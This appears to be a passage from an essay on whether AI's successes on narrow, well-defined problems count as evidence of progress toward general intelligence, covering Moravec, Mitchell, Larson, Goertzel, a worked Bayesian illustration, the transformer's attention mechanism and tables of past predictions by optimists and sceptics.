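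Moravec's paradox helps explain why people overrate some successes. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. But Moravec did not conclude that machines would never acquire the skills of a one-year-old. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for a grant-making organisation, lists him among the few people who published forecasts of human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s, based on trends in computing power.

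In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell called the difference that Moravec described "surprisingly resilient". Language models have since made it harder to describe. In 2022, Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* reported that GPT-3 often wrote fluent prose but struggled with basic arithmetic. Unlike prose, arithmetic has perfectly clear rules, so the second step of the selection argument predicts that GPT-3 would find arithmetic easier.

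Language models learn from examples, and people have written down far more prose than worked sums. The supply of data therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a task has clear rules. The models' successes are still a selected sample, but sceptics can no longer assume that an ill-defined task is a hard one. A better prediction might be that the models will do worst at things people rarely record, such as how to carry a full tray through a crowd, or an unspoken agreement between two departments about a room.

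### Mitchell and Larson

Mitchell describes four fallacies in thinking about AI, and the first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, she identifies common sense as the obstacle that people overlook. Another fallacy is to assume that a program has an ability because of the name someone gave it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. By 2021, programs had beaten people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, but it tested only limited versions of general language understanding, and programs could exploit statistical shortcuts in many such tests.

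This is good evidence that people overestimate particular successes. It is weaker evidence against a continuum from narrow to general intelligence, because progress could be continuous and still have far to go.

Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that successes on narrow problems are easy gains that bring the field no closer to general intelligence. Larson distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction draws out what follows from given statements, induction generalises from examples, and abduction guesses at an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained. He argues that rule-based programs rely on deduction and machine learning on induction, but that general intelligence needs abduction, which nobody knows how to program.

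The ARC puzzles and games require guesses of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra did well on both, which is evidence against Larson's view that the gap is real and that more examples would not close it. Larson could correctly reply that the games are tiny worlds with few possible explanations, but that would make the difference one of degree, and his argument was meant to show a difference in kind.

### How much should one success count?

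An illustration with invented numbers shows why the kind of success matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain method leads to general intelligence. The method then solves a narrow problem with clear rules. The chance of this success was 0.9 if the method does lead to general intelligence and 0.7 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it does is now

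(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 = 24 per cent

Suppose instead that the method solves unfamiliar problems for which nobody prepared it, and that the chances of this were 0.6 and 0.1. The probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60 per cent

The same rule gives the effect of a failure:

| Starting from 20 per cent | After a success | After a failure |
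|---|---|---|
| Narrow problem with clear rules | 24% | 8% |
| Unfamiliar problems | 60% | 10% |

In these terms, the selection argument is the claim that 0.7 is close to 0.9. Narrow success still removes one reason for doubt, because a method that failed even on the easy problems would look much less promising.

Small gains can also add up. If ten narrow successes were independent, they would raise the probability from 20 to about 76 per cent. Sceptics therefore have to argue that the successes are not independent, and they have a good case. Chess, Go and shogi all have complete rules and a definite winner, so once AlphaZero's method has worked on one, success on the next adds little evidence. A mixed set of problems would give stronger evidence if the same method solved them all.

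### What the transformer took from translation

The most important counterexample also comes from machine translation. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a paper about translating English into German and French.

The transformer's central operation, attention, lets the network interpret each word using the others. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that word i gives to word j is

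w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over all the words m. The network then updates word i with the average of all the values, using these weights. In Bar-Hillel's story, suppose the scores q · k / √d for "pen" are 2 with "box", 1 with "toy" and 0 with "John". Ignoring the other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's representation of "pen" now depends mostly on "box", which could help it to choose the right kind of pen. Training determines the numbers that produce the scores.

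Earlier translation networks also used attention, but they read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer processes all the words of a training sentence at once, so developers could train it on far more text. In 2018 OpenAI created the first GPT model by training part of the transformer design to predict the next word in books.

The translation network was narrow. If asked in English to summarise a letter, it would have translated the request into German. Later models reused only its design, and their range came from training on text about almost everything. The transformer is therefore strong evidence that work on a narrow problem can advance the field, even when the system built for that problem is not general.

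Translation is weak evidence that well-structured problems lead to general intelligence, because although it is a single task, it has no complete rules and no definite test of success. Dreyfus classed it among the problems he thought digital computers could not handle, and Bar-Hillel thought it required knowledge of the whole world. Work on a problem like that may be more likely to produce general methods than work on chess.

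Other methods have made the same journey:

| Narrow project | What broader systems reused | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2015 | Shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable, now part of every transformer | The trained image classifiers |
| Atari games and simulated robots, 2017 | Training on people's choices between two attempts, later used to make language models follow instructions | The trained players and robot controllers |
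| Deep Blue | Very little | The chess chips and hand-made features |
| Expert systems such as MYCIN | Little | The hand-written rules |

Most items in the last column are knowledge of a single subject, either written by people or learned by a network. What survived is mostly methods for learning. This fits Sutton's view that methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the long run.

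But this record is a selected sample too, because tracing the history of today's language models turns up the narrow projects that contributed to them and misses the many that led nowhere. To estimate how much a typical narrow success contributes, researchers would have to list such projects before knowing the outcome and later count how many proved useful.

### Different in kind or in degree?

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, thinks that creating systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones. He restates this view, which he calls the core AGI hypothesis, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He contrasts it with the view, common among people impressed by recent neural networks, that improving current systems will lead step by step to human-level ability.

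Goertzel applies the hypothesis to language models, which he calls "closed-scope". They seem general because they cover a large share of the tasks that appear on the internet, more than any one person could. But he thinks they can't go far beyond those tasks, while humanity keeps inventing new ones. He concludes that gradually improving language models is not a practical route to human-level AGI, though they could be useful parts of a different design.

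The hypothesis is hard to test as he states it, because he does not specify how broad a system has to be before the difference appears. His view of language models is easier to check. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a system whose abilities emerge entirely from lower-level processes, as they do in a neural network. By 2023 he accepted that language models had made part of this claim false. Since then, Corrêa and colleagues' disguised planning tasks and the ARC games have tested models on previously unpublished problems, and the best models did well on both.

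Language models have become able to do more kinds of tasks through many improvements to the same basic design, which supports the gradual view for systems that were broad from the start. This does not show that a narrow system can become general in the same way. More training made AlphaZero better at chess but never enabled it to read a sentence. On present evidence, Goertzel seems right about the difference between AlphaZero and a general system, but probably too pessimistic about how far language models could develop.

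### When solved problems stop counting

AI researchers often complain that people stop regarding the ability to solve a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine has solved it. This tendency is called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Chess is the usual example. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history of the field, according to which early researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Someone who believed this might have given a program without general methods only a 0.1 chance of beating the world champion. With the other invented numbers unchanged, Deep Blue's victory would then have raised the probability that it had general methods from 20 to 69 per cent. But Deep Blue won with a narrow method, so the 0.1 had been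 far too low. In this case people were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

Critics are easier to fault when they dismiss a success without looking at the method. Dreyfus wrote that programs that imitated investment bankers "merely show" that some human activities are simple enough to formalise. If every successful program shows that its task never needed intelligence, no program could ever count as intelligent.

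Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Millhouse and colleagues report that the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted mere competence with knowing "what to do when you don't know what to do", and that David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, was more willing to call skill in a narrow domain intelligent. Krakauer could accept Deep Blue as intelligent without thinking it brought general intelligence any closer.

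### The record of predictions

The best-known optimistic predictions are the four that Herbert Simon made in 1957 for the next ten years. Dreyfus quotes them in full. The table adds some later predictions that Muehlhauser and Mitchell collected.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion after 40 years |
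| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important theorem within ten years | After 39 years, a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which a person had proposed |
| Simon, 1957: critics will value a computer's music within ten years | Not by 1967, though in 1997 an audience took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs, within ten years | This has not happened |
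| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | Not by 1980, and not yet |
| The mathematician I. J. Good, 1962: intelligent machines will cause an explosion in science in about 1978 | This did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | This did not happen |
| Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, 2008: AI will pass human level in the mid-2020s | Disputed |

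Some famous predictions were less extreme than they sound. Muehlhauser points out that Simon's 1960 forecast also discussed the work people would keep because they had the greatest advantage in it, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Minsky denied having said in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. But many less famous computer scientists were optimistic too. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 59 per cent expected human-level systems within 50 years, or by 2022.

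The sceptics' predictions have also had mixed results. One item in the next table comes from Papert's hostile summary in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), so Dreyfus may have put it more carefully.

| Sceptical claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no imaginable program can tell which kind of pen held the box | Failed |
| Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*: automatic translation will "never approach" that of qualified people | Failed for widely used languages |
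| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can manage only a small part of chess and Go | Failed |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can't handle ordinary language | Failed, though hand-written rules never achieved it |
| Dreyfus, 1967, according to Papert: a computer-controlled arm would be too slow for table tennis | Failed; in 2024 a DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people |
| Scientific American, 2022: image generators can't draw a horse riding an astronaut, and GPT-3 struggles with arithmetic | True then, but newer systems can do both |
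| Scientific American, 2022: AI is unreliable in unusual circumstances | Still holds, to a smaller extent |
| Scientific American, 2022: general human-level AI is probably decades away | Undecided |

The optimists mostly got the dates wrong, while most of the failed sceptical claims were about what machines could never do. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen is no longer a good test, because it has been in print for more than 60 years and is probably in every large model's training data. But models also handle new sentences of the same kind, because training on huge amounts of text gave them something close to the encyclopaedia that he thought absurd. His advice that people should check and correct a machine's translations has lasted better, and people still do this when a mistake would be expensive.

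Dreyfus argued that a chess program would have to define "danger" using other features of the position, and define those features using danger, which is circular. His prediction about chess failed because Deep Blue looked far enough ahead to see many of the dangers happen, so it could use cruder definitions. On language, Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with those methods. Dreyfus had also quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a machine whose individual parts have no simple function. A neural network fits that description well, although it runs on digital chips. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) presented his book as "a view of a bygone period of history", and the rule-based approach he had attacked was in decline.

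Machines have since progressed more on some of Mitchell's examples than on others. She listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Her paper began with the failed promise of self-driving cars by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen and prepared. Housekeeping robots, another of her examples, still can't do what a human cleaner does in an unfamiliar home.

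The claim that AI has succeeded only with well-structured problems is the hardest to check, because successes are usually recorded only when an agreed test can show them. If a language model helped an exams office settle a dispute that nobody had defined, the staff might disagree about whether it had helped, and the case would not appear in any table of results.
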